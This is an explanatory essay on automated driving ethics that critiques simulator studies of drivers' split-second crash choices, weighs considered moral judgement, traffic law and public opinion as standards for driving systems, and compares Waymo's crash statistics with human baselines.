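Part of the problem is that the times used to label the trials don't measure how long participants had to decide. The rear vehicle always pulled out when the participant was about two seconds away, and until then the two vehicles in the other lane posed no conflict. Participants in the seven-second trials had more time to notice that one of the vehicles was a bus, but no more time to decide what to do about the conflict.

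The order of the trials matters too. Everyone met the six situations in the same order, and the results look different when set out that way:

| Trial | Vehicle that pulled out | Time in view | Harm-minimising choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Truck | 4 s | 65% |
| 2 | Bus | 5 s | 65% |
| 3 | Truck | 5 s | 84% |
| 4 | Bus | 7 s | 32% |
| 5 | Bus | 4 s | 23% |
| 6 | Truck | 7 s | 90% |

The share rose from one trial to the next when the truck pulled out and fell each time when the bus did. Trial order fits both patterns, but time in view fits only the truck trials. Participants probably learned to stay out of the left lane, which would have helped their score when the bus was in that lane and hurt it when the bus was coming at them. The average for five seconds may be highest only because both five-second trials came early. Since the order never varied, the data cannot separate learning from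 time, but they give little reason to think that five seconds is better for moral judgement than seven.

Wang and colleagues offer other explanations for the drop. The city bus had no visible passengers, so participants may have assumed it was fairly empty. The researchers also point to earlier studies in which people with more time sometimes made fewer harm-minimising choices. The first explanation is reasonable, but anyone who accepts it must also explain why 65% of participants spared the same kind of bus in the second trial.

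Participants also swerved right about twice as often as left. Wang and colleagues suggest that this instinct may come from "a learned risk analysis", because the danger was ahead and to the left, which made the right the sensible way out. They conclude that the choices were "not arbitrary". They also note that participants swerved less often when the truck pulled out than when the bus did, as if some were prepared to hit the truck to spare the bus. This is their best evidence that participants were at least partly making a decision.

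The responses can fairly be called non-arbitrary, since moving away from a threat is sensible and people may well have learned to do it from years of driving. But it doesn't require any thought about who is on the bus. The published averages imply that participants steered left in about 19 of the 93 trials where this meant hitting the bus, and about equally often in the 93 trials where it meant hitting the truck and sparing the bus. Drivers choosing between the two vehicles should have steered left more often when the truck was there.

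The scoring makes the choices look more moral than they may have been. A participant who froze and drove straight on hit whichever vehicle had pulled out, which counted as harm-minimising if it was the truck and as a failure if it was the bus. This helps explain why the average was 80% in the truck trials and 40% in the bus trials. Wang and colleagues report that the overall average of 60% was significantly above 50%, but running off the road counted in a participant's favour in both kinds of trial, so someone who ignored which vehicle was which could have scored above 50%.

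### Quick answers to questions about automated cars

Surveys separate time pressure from the difficulty of steering. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, showed participants drawings adapted from the Moral Machine, a huge online survey of such dilemmas, and asked them what an automated car should be programmed to do. In the simplest case, the car had to kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger.

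People told to answer within five seconds chose to sacrifice the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those given 30 seconds. The difference was larger when there were two passengers. Among participants asked to imagine themselves as the pedestrian, 4.3% chose to sacrifice the pedestrian when answering quickly, compared with 60% when given longer.

Frank and colleagues interpret the quick answers as following a rule against harming innocent pedestrians, and the slow ones as giving more weight to the number of lives. The case with two passengers fits this interpretation fairly well, but the case with one life on each side cannot test it, because neither option saves more people. Whether or not this interpretation is right, the quick answers differed from the slow ones in a consistent direction, rather than just being noisier.

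The size of the effect is less certain. The survey software let people run over the limit, so the researchers dropped anyone in the quick group who took more than about seven seconds and anyone in the slow group who took less. This removed 198 of the 807 participants in the first study. It also undid some of the benefit of random assignment, since naturally fast and slow people may differ in other ways. A laboratory version with 128 people enforced the time limit and excluded nobody. The difference there was smaller, 39% against 50% for people who judged as observers, but in the same direction.

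Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, found a weaker effect in a survey of 406 people. Participants wanted the car to swerve away from the pedestrians in 64% of cases under a 15-second limit and in 61% without one. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

The two surveys suggest that people's opinions about the right outcome depend somewhat on how long they have to form them, but neither survey measured how people drive. Five seconds spent looking at a drawing is longer than the whole emergency in most of the simulator studies, and 15 seconds hardly counts as an emergency.

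### Brakes, forced choices and other problems with the method

In almost all the experiments at the wheel or in virtual reality, researchers had to prevent participants from braking, because otherwise many would have avoided the dilemma. In the experiment by Faulhaber and colleagues, people came into view about 55 metres ahead of a car travelling at 36 km/h. With working brakes, a driver who took a full second to react and then braked hard would have stopped in about 17 metres. Four seconds is enough time to choose whom to hit, but a driver at that speed could brake to a stop in less time than that.

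Disabling the brakes creates a serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the experiments' results to real emergencies. Drivers mostly brake when they see danger, and the experiments study what they do when braking is impossible. A driver who presses the brake pedal also loses time finding out that it does not work. The practice drive in the study by Wang and colleagues did not prepare participants for this, because the pedals worked normally.

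Forced choices can also make people appear to have preferences they don't have. When Tolmeijer and colleagues added "no preference" to the usual options, participants chose it in 18.9% of cases. Most experiments would have recorded those answers as decisions to sacrifice someone. Simulators have a similar problem, because the car always ends up somewhere, even if the driver didn't choose where.

Repeating the dilemma gives researchers more data from each person, but it removes the surprise, because after the first crash participants know what kind of experiment they are in. Pradhan and colleagues avoided this by staging one crash per driver, which left them only 16 responses to analyse. Getting both surprise and a large number of choices seems to require recruiting far more people.

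The groups that used a steering wheel were small (16, 31 and 32 people), and students made up much of the virtual-reality samples. Age and experience could matter a good deal, particularly if swerving is a learned response, because a student who has barely driven has had little chance to learn it.

Virtual reality itself seems to be a smaller problem. In 2019, Sütfeld and colleagues found little difference between text and a headset, apart from somewhat more concern for elderly people in the realistic scenes of their second study. So a gap between survey answers and behaviour in a simulator more probably comes from surprise, lack of time and the difficulty of controlling the car. However, the headset users in that comparison were pressing keys. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a similar criticism of the 2017 experiment, that keyboard control and a warning tone made the situation less like driving.

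### The gap between what people say and what they do

Research on other dilemmas doesn't support the simple conclusion that people have good principles and abandon them in an emergency. Pucci and Gagliardi discuss experiments on the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a trolley is to push someone off a bridge into its path. In one, people were more willing to minimise harm when they had to act than when they were asked about it. Of the people who read about the case, 20% said that pushing was acceptable and only 10% said that they would do it, but 70% of those who faced it in virtual reality, with ten seconds to decide, pushed.

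The review finds that people in virtual reality generally make harm-minimising choices, though the two-second driving experiment is one of the exceptions. Results for driving range from 43% in that experiment to about 95% among people with four seconds and a keyboard. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Gao and colleagues, which used a simulator and a questionnaire to study drivers' instinctive reactions and found 73%. Pucci and Gagliardi did not follow a formal protocol for systematic reviews, and they warn that the experiments differ too much to compare easily, so an average of these percentages would mean very little.

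A driver might hit the larger group for at least four reasons. The driver may not have seen the people, may have seen them but steered too late, may have reacted to the nearest threat, or may have preferred that outcome. Only the last is a moral choice that conflicts with the survey answer. The best way to separate it from the others is to include trials in which one path is clear, as two of the experiments did. In both, time pressure or surprise made some people hit something even though one path was clear. Pradhan and colleagues had no such trial, so their gap of 25 percentage points could consist entirely of drivers who would have hit the bus even if the right side had been open.

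Values may still influence fast responses. Pucci and Gagliardi describe an experiment with 88 people in which some participants first did a task meant to make them feel protective towards children. When they then had to decide quickly in a virtual car, those participants hit a child less often than the others did. With more time, the groups did not differ significantly. The result needs repeating, but it fits the idea that what people care about can shape what they notice and do before they have time to reason.

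For now, people's survey answers are a poor guide to what they would do with two seconds to steer. In the study that compared drivers' actions with their own later judgments, only half did what they later called most ethical. Actions are also a poor guide to beliefs, since a driver who steers into a bus does not necessarily believe that was the right choice. Someone who says that a human would have spared the larger group may be right about what most people think should happen, but the evidence that drivers can reliably spare the larger group comes from people who had four seconds, knew the choice was coming and only had to press a key.

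## Considered moral judgement as the baseline

If two seconds at the wheel reveal little about what people think is right, one alternative is to ask them when they have time to think, and to hold the machine to that answer. Several philosophers and engineers have argued along these lines, because the people who design an automated driving system (ADS) do have time. The argument runs:

1. We excuse drivers who make a bad choice in a sudden emergency because they had no time to think.
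2. The behaviour of an ADS in the same emergency was settled in advance by people who did have time.
3. So the excuse does not carry over to the ADS, and its conduct should meet the standard of considered moral judgement.

### The argument from advance programming

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) imagines a driver who is startled by a small animal, swerves into oncoming traffic and kills a family. Lin thinks the driver would probably not be prosecuted, because a forced, split-second reaction involves no forethought, malice or negligence. Lin holds programmers and manufacturers responsible for making better decisions than the startled driver, because they face no urgent deadline and do not work "under the sanctuary of reasonable instincts". Lin drew the same contrast between premeditated and reflexive acts in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, a 2013 essay for The Atlantic.

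Goodall (2014), a transport researcher, also stresses in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that an ADS applies logic that people developed months or years earlier. But Goodall calls this a disadvantage, because a human driver can decide how to crash in real time. The evidence on response times mostly supports Lin on this point, because drivers in sudden emergencies rarely have time to make such a decision.

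*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a truck that leaves its lane and heads for an automated car with five passengers. The car can save them only by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. The case resembles a trolley problem, except that the important decision is made at the planning stage by engineers, lawyers, manufacturers and ordinary citizens, who can take as many considerations into account as they like, rather than by one person on the spot. In a footnote, Nyholm and Smids suggest that different principles might therefore suit the two cases. Minimising expected deaths could be a reasonable aim for people writing a policy but too harsh a test for a driver who has to react immediately.

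Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue from self-interest that all self-driving cars should have the same harm-minimising setting. Suppose a crash will kill either one person or five. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the six has a one in six chance of dying if cars spare the larger group, and a five in six chance if they spare the smaller. Each owner would still be tempted to buy a car that protects its passengers first, but if everyone did, all would be in more danger. People can reason and coordinate like this only if they can plan ahead.

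Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, objects that after a crash people will want a moral justification for what the car did, and an account of what everyone had selfish reasons to accept does not provide one. People's odds of being the passenger are also less equal than the argument requires, since someone who walks everywhere will never be one.

### Excuses, justifications and sudden emergencies

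A justified act is right, or at least permissible, in the circumstances. An excused act is wrong, but the person does not deserve blame for it. For example, breaking a car window to rescue a child from the heat is justified, while breaking one during a seizure is excused.

The argument from advance programming depends on treating lack of time as an excuse. On that view, the startled driver did the wrong thing, and an ADS, which lacks that excuse, ought to do the right thing. But if the driver did all that anyone could reasonably ask, the driver did nothing wrong and needs no excuse. We would then need a separate reason to ask more of the ADS.

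Negligence law is closer to this second view. Under the "sudden emergency" doctrine, a driver facing an emergency they did not create has to act as a reasonable person would in the same emergency. They are not negligent merely because a better response was available.

The Alaska Supreme Court considered the doctrine in *Lyons v. Midnight Sun Transportation Services* (1996). Esther Hunter-Lyons had pulled out of a car park in Anchorage in front of a truck. The truck driver braked and steered left, but she kept moving into the road, and the collision killed her. Her husband's expert said the driver would have avoided the collision if he had stayed in his lane. The company's expert replied that steering left is a normal response to a vehicle coming from the right, and generally the safest. The parties also disputed whether the truck had been speeding. The jury found the driver negligent but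 decided that his negligence had not legally caused the death.

The court let the verdict stand but told judges not to instruct juries on sudden emergencies except in unusual cases. Under the ordinary test, jurors already consider what a reasonable person would do in the circumstances, including any emergency. A separate instruction might make them think that the law is easier on drivers who face emergencies.

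If that is right, lack of time changes the standard the law holds a driver to, rather than excusing a failure to meet it. The argument can still hold, because the designers had plenty of time. But it then supports a less demanding standard, what reasonable designers would have done, which may fall well short of what an ideal moral judge would choose.

Lin says that drivers usually have neither the time nor the information to make the best decision, and advance planning supplies only the time. In the truck example, Nyholm and Smids point out that the car can only estimate the truck's weight, the grip of the road and whether the pedestrian will jump clear. The truck driver might also steer back at the last moment. If an ADS makes the wrong choice because of something it could not have detected, its makers have much the same excuse as a driver, provided that they gave it adequate sensors.

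People usually picture considered moral judgement as having both time and full information. But the argument gives no reason to judge an ADS by facts that nobody could have known before the crash. At most, it supports judging the ADS against the policy that people would choose after careful thought, given what the car could detect.

Drivers also have some time to plan. Several American states tell them "don't veer for deer", and a driver who has heard this for years has had time to think about it. Yet we would probably forgive someone who swerved, because knowing a rule is different from being able to follow it when startled. So part of what we excuse is a failure to act on one's judgement. An ADS can fail in other ways, but it does not panic, and this may justify a higher standard better than the time its designers had to plan.

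### What designers settle in advance

Goodall sketches how an ADS might choose between paths when a crash is likely. For each path, it would add up the possible outcomes, weighting how bad each one is by how likely it is:

expected harm of a path = sum of (severity of outcome × probability of outcome on that path)

In Goodall's example, a bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on, or try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane, but otherwise causes a worse crash than hitting the bus head-on.

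Suppose, for illustration, that the designers give the head-on crash a severity of 5 and the failed attempt to squeeze past a severity of 8. If the bus has a 10% chance of returning to its lane, squeezing past has an expected harm of 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the car should take the head-on crash. If the chance is 50%, the expected harm falls to 4, so the car should try to squeeze past.

The designers had time to choose the 5 and the 8, but the ADS had to estimate the 10% or 50% in an instant. Nobody decided beforehand that this car would hit this bus. Similarly, a hospital that writes rules for who gets treated first has to defend those rules, but it never chose which patient would wait on a particular night.

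Much of a modern ADS is learned and may contain no table of severities. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its driving resembles recorded human driving or scores well in simulation. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Lu, Fu and colleagues, including researchers at Waymo, trained a driving model on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities and combined imitation with simple rewards for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. This reduced failures in the hardest scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone.

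The engineers in that study chose the data, the rewards and the tests, but not which way the model would steer if a bus came at it on a bridge. A model that only imitates people could even pick up, without anyone approving them, the habitual reactions that are excusable in drivers according to the argument.

So people don't always decide an ADS's reaction in advance. But its makers can foresee many kinds of emergency, test the system on them in simulation, and retrain it if they dislike the result. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering, argues that manufacturers may fairly say they don't program trolley problems, but the car will still do something in such a situation, and it is fair to ask what. Makers who never checked are responsible for not checking, which is different from having chosen the outcome.

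Another difficulty is how to build a moral principle into a learned system, since its network has no explicit rules. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts that this defeats proposals to feed dilemmas into a crash algorithm to calculate the permissible action. But Keeling distinguishes a method for making decisions from a standard for judging them. A utilitarian can hold that the best act is the one with the best consequences without wanting people to constantly calculate consequences. Considered moral judgement could likewise be the standard for assessing a learned ADS, even if the ADS doesn't use moral rules to make decisions.

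### Whether judgements about crashes can become rules

Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. In its 2017 report, the commission considered a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others. Under German law, this driver acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable, which is close to what philosophers call an excuse. The commission warned that such judgements are made in retrospect and take special circumstances into account, so it is hard to turn them into general rules in advance, or into software.

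This is a serious problem for anyone deriving a program from verdicts on individual drivers, but less of one for general policies. A court might forgive a driver because she was terrified for her children, but an ADS needs no equivalent rule. The difficult circumstances are those that affect what was right, such as who caused the danger and who had agreed to run the risk.

The commission did endorse some rules. In an unavoidable accident, an ADS must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, or offset victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, but those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish a policy made before anyone knows who will be hurt, which can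 lower everyone's risk, from a choice between identified people, which trades one life for another.

In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), Julian De Freitas and colleagues reject any use of such dilemmas in engineering or policy. They argue that real dilemmas are rare and that a car could hardly recognise one in time. When dilemmas are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one emergency in 10,000 is a true dilemma, and a detector catches it but also gives a false alarm in 1% of the others. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real dilemma. A car that chose a victim whenever the detector raised an alarm would nearly always do so when it could have avoided hitting anyone.

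Keeling replies that criticising dilemmas for not improving software is "like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver". Dilemmas are useful for finding out which things matter morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an automated car could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. Most people would not think the car must do this, so minimising harm cannot be the only thing that matters.

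Dilemmas may help us work out principles but still make a poor test of an automated driving system, because a developer could spend years tuning performance in cases that almost never occur. Those principles would also apply to ordinary driving. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Goodall points out that drivers make an ethical decision whenever they transfer risk from one person to another, for example by crossing the centre line to give a cyclist more room.

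The public does care about dilemmas. In *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* (2021), 1,006 people divided 100 points among ten legal, technical and ethical challenges for automated cars. Dilemmas received the most, an average of 13.8 points. An even split would have given each challenge 10, so people thought dilemmas more important than the rest, but not overwhelmingly so.

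Even when a dilemma does arise, careful thought may lead to an ordinary response. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that, given how little the car can know, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. If the tyres can provide 7 metres per second squared in total and the car uses 4 of that to turn, only about 5.7 is left for braking, so the car would hit whatever is in its new path at a higher speed.

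Goodall says that braking and swerving together is often more effective at motorway speeds. That makes sense if there is free space to swerve into, but in Davnall's dilemma there is somebody on either path. If Davnall is right, the considered answer is to brake and stay in lane, which is what most drivers in rear-end emergencies do anyway.

### Whose judgement counts

Anyone who makes considered judgement the baseline must also say whose judgement they mean. The best-known attempt to measure public opinion is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors see drawings of an automated car with failed brakes and choose between two outcomes. Each session has 13 dilemmas. They vary nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

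In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones, meaning that people spared the young in about three out of four choices between the two.

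Countries fell into three broad groups, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which includes Japan and several other Asian countries. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern group, which includes much of Latin America. People from countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A worldwide average would hide these differences, but separate standards for each country would make a pedestrian's claim to protection depend on which country they were in.

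Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when people rated how likely they were to buy an automated car, from 0 to 100, the median was 59 if the government did not require this sort of sacrifice and 21 if it did.

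Nyholm gives three reasons not to build ethical arguments on these findings. Most people had little experience of automated cars and may change their minds. The surveys recorded preferences without asking for reasons. And people's attitudes were inconsistent, since nobody could defend a rule under which everyone else's car minimises harm but their own protects them. (The inconsistency may be less damaging than it looks. People can sincerely think an act right and still not want to pay for it.)

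The Moral Machine has its own problems. Its visitors were volunteers, young, educated men were over-represented, and participants had to choose which group to spare. In a 2020 reply to the study, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose to treat the potential victims equally, and most did so for characteristics such as age and sex. This fits the earlier finding that people often pick "no preference" when a survey allows it.

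A more basic objection is that clicking through 13 cartoons does not amount to considered judgement. Participants know the outcomes for certain, but nobody asks them to discuss the cases, hear objections or revise their answers. People given 30 seconds answer somewhat differently from people given five seconds, so a website visitor's first reaction may differ from what they would conclude after an hour. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) goes further, arguing that it is a mistake to use dilemmas as benchmarks for whether an algorithm acts ethically.

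Existing laws can also influence people's moral judgements. Huang, in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (2019), told people about a driverless car that avoided two cyclists by crashing into a ditch, seriously injuring its passenger. Some read that the law required the car to minimise casualties, some that it required the car to protect its passengers, and the rest that there was no such law. People were more likely to call the sacrifice morally required if they had read that the law demanded it, and more likely to call it morally prohibited if they had read that the law required the car to protect its passengers. If a government polls the public after making a rule, the rule may therefore have created some of the support it finds.

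Some philosophers would still give the public a say. Johannes Himmelreich argues that people disagree about moral principles, so society needs a compromise that most of them can accept. Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough, because a majority can favour an immoral rule. Public preference and the German commission's rules conflict over sparing the young. The preference for doing so is one of the strongest results of the Moral Machine, but the rules would forbid manufacturers to act on it.

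*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (2021) proposes a middle course in which survey results are one input. They would be checked for prejudice and compared with ethical theories, and both would be adjusted until they fit. This comes much closer to what "considered" ought to mean. But somebody has to decide which public preferences are prejudices, so the proposal only partly settles whose judgement counts.

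In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked professional ethicists to judge ordinary traffic situations, varying the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules and whether there was a collision. The 457 ethicists in the final sample tended to agree, although they favoured different moral theories. Their agreement is encouraging for everyday driving, but these situations were not life-threatening. The driver's character also had the most consistent influence on the judgements, and it is unclear what would replace it when the driver is an ADS.

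### Traffic law as a ready-made answer

Gerdes thinks society has already done most of the necessary reflection, because legislators, judges and juries have spent more than a century working out what road users owe one another. He and his collaborators, working with Ford, reduced these obligations to a duty of care. Under this duty, an ADS should obey traffic law except where it has to break a rule to avoid a collision, and even then it must meet its duty to everyone else. If a cyclist swerves in front of the car, the car may cross a double yellow line into an empty lane, but it may not swerve into an oncoming car whose driver has done nothing wrong.

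If someone else creates the conflict, the ADS should use its full abilities to avoid hitting that person, "without dragging anybody else into it". It does not count likely victims. In the example of the truck and the elderly pedestrian, the car would brake as hard as it could and stay off the pavement, even if all five passengers died.

This standard has clear advantages over a vote. It already has public authority, people can know what to expect from an automated car, and engineers can translate much of it into requirements such as a safe following distance. It can also be met with less capable sensors, because the car does not have to predict who would survive each possible crash.

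Goodall doubts that the law is specific enough, and borrows an example from Lin in which a branch lies across the lane. A sensible driver would cross the centre line to pass it, but a car that followed the law literally would wait until someone cleared the branch. The example is not very convincing, since American traffic codes commonly allow drivers to go round an obstruction if the way is clear. Goodall's underlying worry is better founded, because a programmer still has to define "obstruction" and "safe" for a machine that can never identify objects with complete certainty.

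The duty of care also becomes vague when the danger to a bystander is small. Nyholm and Smids suggest that many people would accept a 1% chance of killing a pedestrian to save five passengers, even if they would object when the pedestrian's death was certain. A rule against involving bystanders seems to forbid this, yet every car that passes a pedestrian imposes some risk. Somebody has to set a threshold, and the legal requirement that the risk be reasonable does little to determine what it should be.

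This may no longer be a standard of considered moral judgement. Courts developed the duty of care for human drivers and fitted it to what humans can do. An ADS that meets it may be doing no more than the law requires of a careful person, which is close to the regulators' baseline of a competent and careful driver. But Gerdes uses the law to decide whom a car may endanger, whereas the regulators' baseline mostly concerns how well the car drives.

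### Whether people judge humans and machines alike

If the argument from advance programming reflects ordinary moral thinking, people should judge machines more harshly than humans who do the same thing in an emergency. *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) tested this in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the scenario, a repairman or a repair robot in a mine could divert a runaway train, killing one miner but saving four.

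Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more for doing nothing. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing. These results suggest that people apply different norms to robots and humans, but they don't show that participants were considering the time designers have to deliberate. Participants may have thought of a robot as a calculating machine.

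A follow-up by Malle and colleagues in 2016 supports that explanation. The difference between human and robot appeared when the robot in the picture looked mechanical, but not when it looked human. Both kinds of robot would have been programmed in advance, so if that were the reason for the difference, appearance should not have mattered. In 2021 Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found that people in both Japan and the United States blamed a robot more than a human for failing to act, so the pattern is not only American.

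The difference seems to be smaller for cars. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (2019) reports that people judged the two largely alike in a series of dilemmas, though they preferred harm-minimising actions somewhat more strongly when the car drove itself.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, studied how people assign blame when a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine kills a pedestrian. If only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both did, people blamed the human more. The human in a shared car is there to catch the machine's mistakes, and people may blame a human who fails at that for reasons unrelated to how fast anyone had to think. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people hold machines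 to a higher standard.

*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) came closest to testing the excuse itself. It compared the blame people gave to human drivers and automated cars for mistakes in situations of varying difficulty. Difficulty affected the blame for both, so people make allowances for a machine. But they blamed the automated car more overall, even in situations that could be harder for a machine than for a person. This roughly fits the idea that people extend only part of the excuse to automated cars, though a general distrust of these cars would produce the same result.

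## The average driver as the baseline

Calculating how often the average driver crashes doesn't require settling a moral argument. The hard part is deciding which crashes and miles to include, because that choice can change the crash rate severalfold.

### Which crashes and which miles

American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022 over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. But those crashes involved about 10.5 million vehicles, so the average vehicle crashed 3.3 times per million miles. Waymo, which gives these figures on its safety record web page, counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the second figure is the right comparison. An automated driving system (ADS) that crashed as often as the average vehicle would look over 70% worse than average if it were compared with the first figure.

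Drivers also leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, estimates that police never hear about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Driverless fleets report much lighter contacts. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. The company therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, and raises the human injury figures to account for unreported crashes. If police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, dividing their count by 0.68 gives the full number.

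With this correction, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.67, which is 82% fewer. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, handled the problem differently. They read operators' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. These judgments are subjective, but they match recorded police involvement fairly well. It appears in the records for 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

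Location can matter even more than reporting. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. Both averages are defensible, but an ADS with 3 injury crashes per million miles would be much safer than Waymo's average driver and much more dangerous than Teoh and colleagues'.

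Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo had driven little or not at all, and neither accounts for the time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) used traffic data to account for it and found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m. People who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population.

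This closer match is fairer in one way, since the ADS does drive on those streets at those hours. But some of the extra risk at night presumably comes from drunk and tired drivers, so matching for time of day compares the ADS with a worse set of drivers.

### Rate ratios and the role of luck

Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. The usual way to compare these rates is to divide the first by the second, which gives a rate ratio of 0.32, meaning Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile.

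A fleet with only 64 crashes could have had 50 or 80 with different luck. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. With *a* crashes in one group and *b* in the other, a standard approximation is:

interval = rate ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

The square root is almost exactly 1/8, because there are so many human crashes that they add almost nothing to it. The interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40, which matches the one Teoh and colleagues report. It lies entirely below 1, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference.

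The estimate for Austin is less certain because there is less data. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure came from two crashes in about half a million miles. The true rate could plausibly have been anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

The interval accounts only for chance, so it would be just as narrow if the researchers had chosen human drivers from the wrong part of the city. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) likewise says that comparing crashes per mile is not valid unless the places and driving conditions match.

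### How many miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that a fleet may have none, and a ratio of zero would then greatly overstate its safety. Statisticians instead calculate an upper limit on the true rate. If that rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

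NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. A fleet would need 3 / 0.000000011, or about 273 million miles without a death, to show that its rate was no higher. The American rate fell to 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, and at that rate the fleet would need about 303 million miles. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.12 for the first half of the year, which would require about 268 million.

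Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance required. But that distance applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 430 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate fatality rate because it considers its mileage still too small for a statistically significant result.

The national rate isn't the ideal comparison because it includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. In the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles driven off freeways. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo had none in the study's 50 million miles, but average drivers would have had only about 1.1 over the same distance, and a third of the time they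 would have had none.

A safe system can also fail this test. An ADS with half the national average death rate would have only about a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death. Showing that it is safer usually requires driving much further and comparing actual deaths, so estimates of the distance required can run to billions of miles.

### What the driverless fleets have achieved

Waymo's latest figures cover Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone. They had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. The comparison includes crashes that were other people's fault.

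The 95% figure comes from very few crashes. Average drivers would have been in about 58 fatal or serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo was in about three. The company confirms such crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication, so a few late reports could noticeably change the percentage, though they could hardly remove the gap.

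| Study | Miles | Type of crash | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious or fatal injury | 95% | 85–99% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78–100% |
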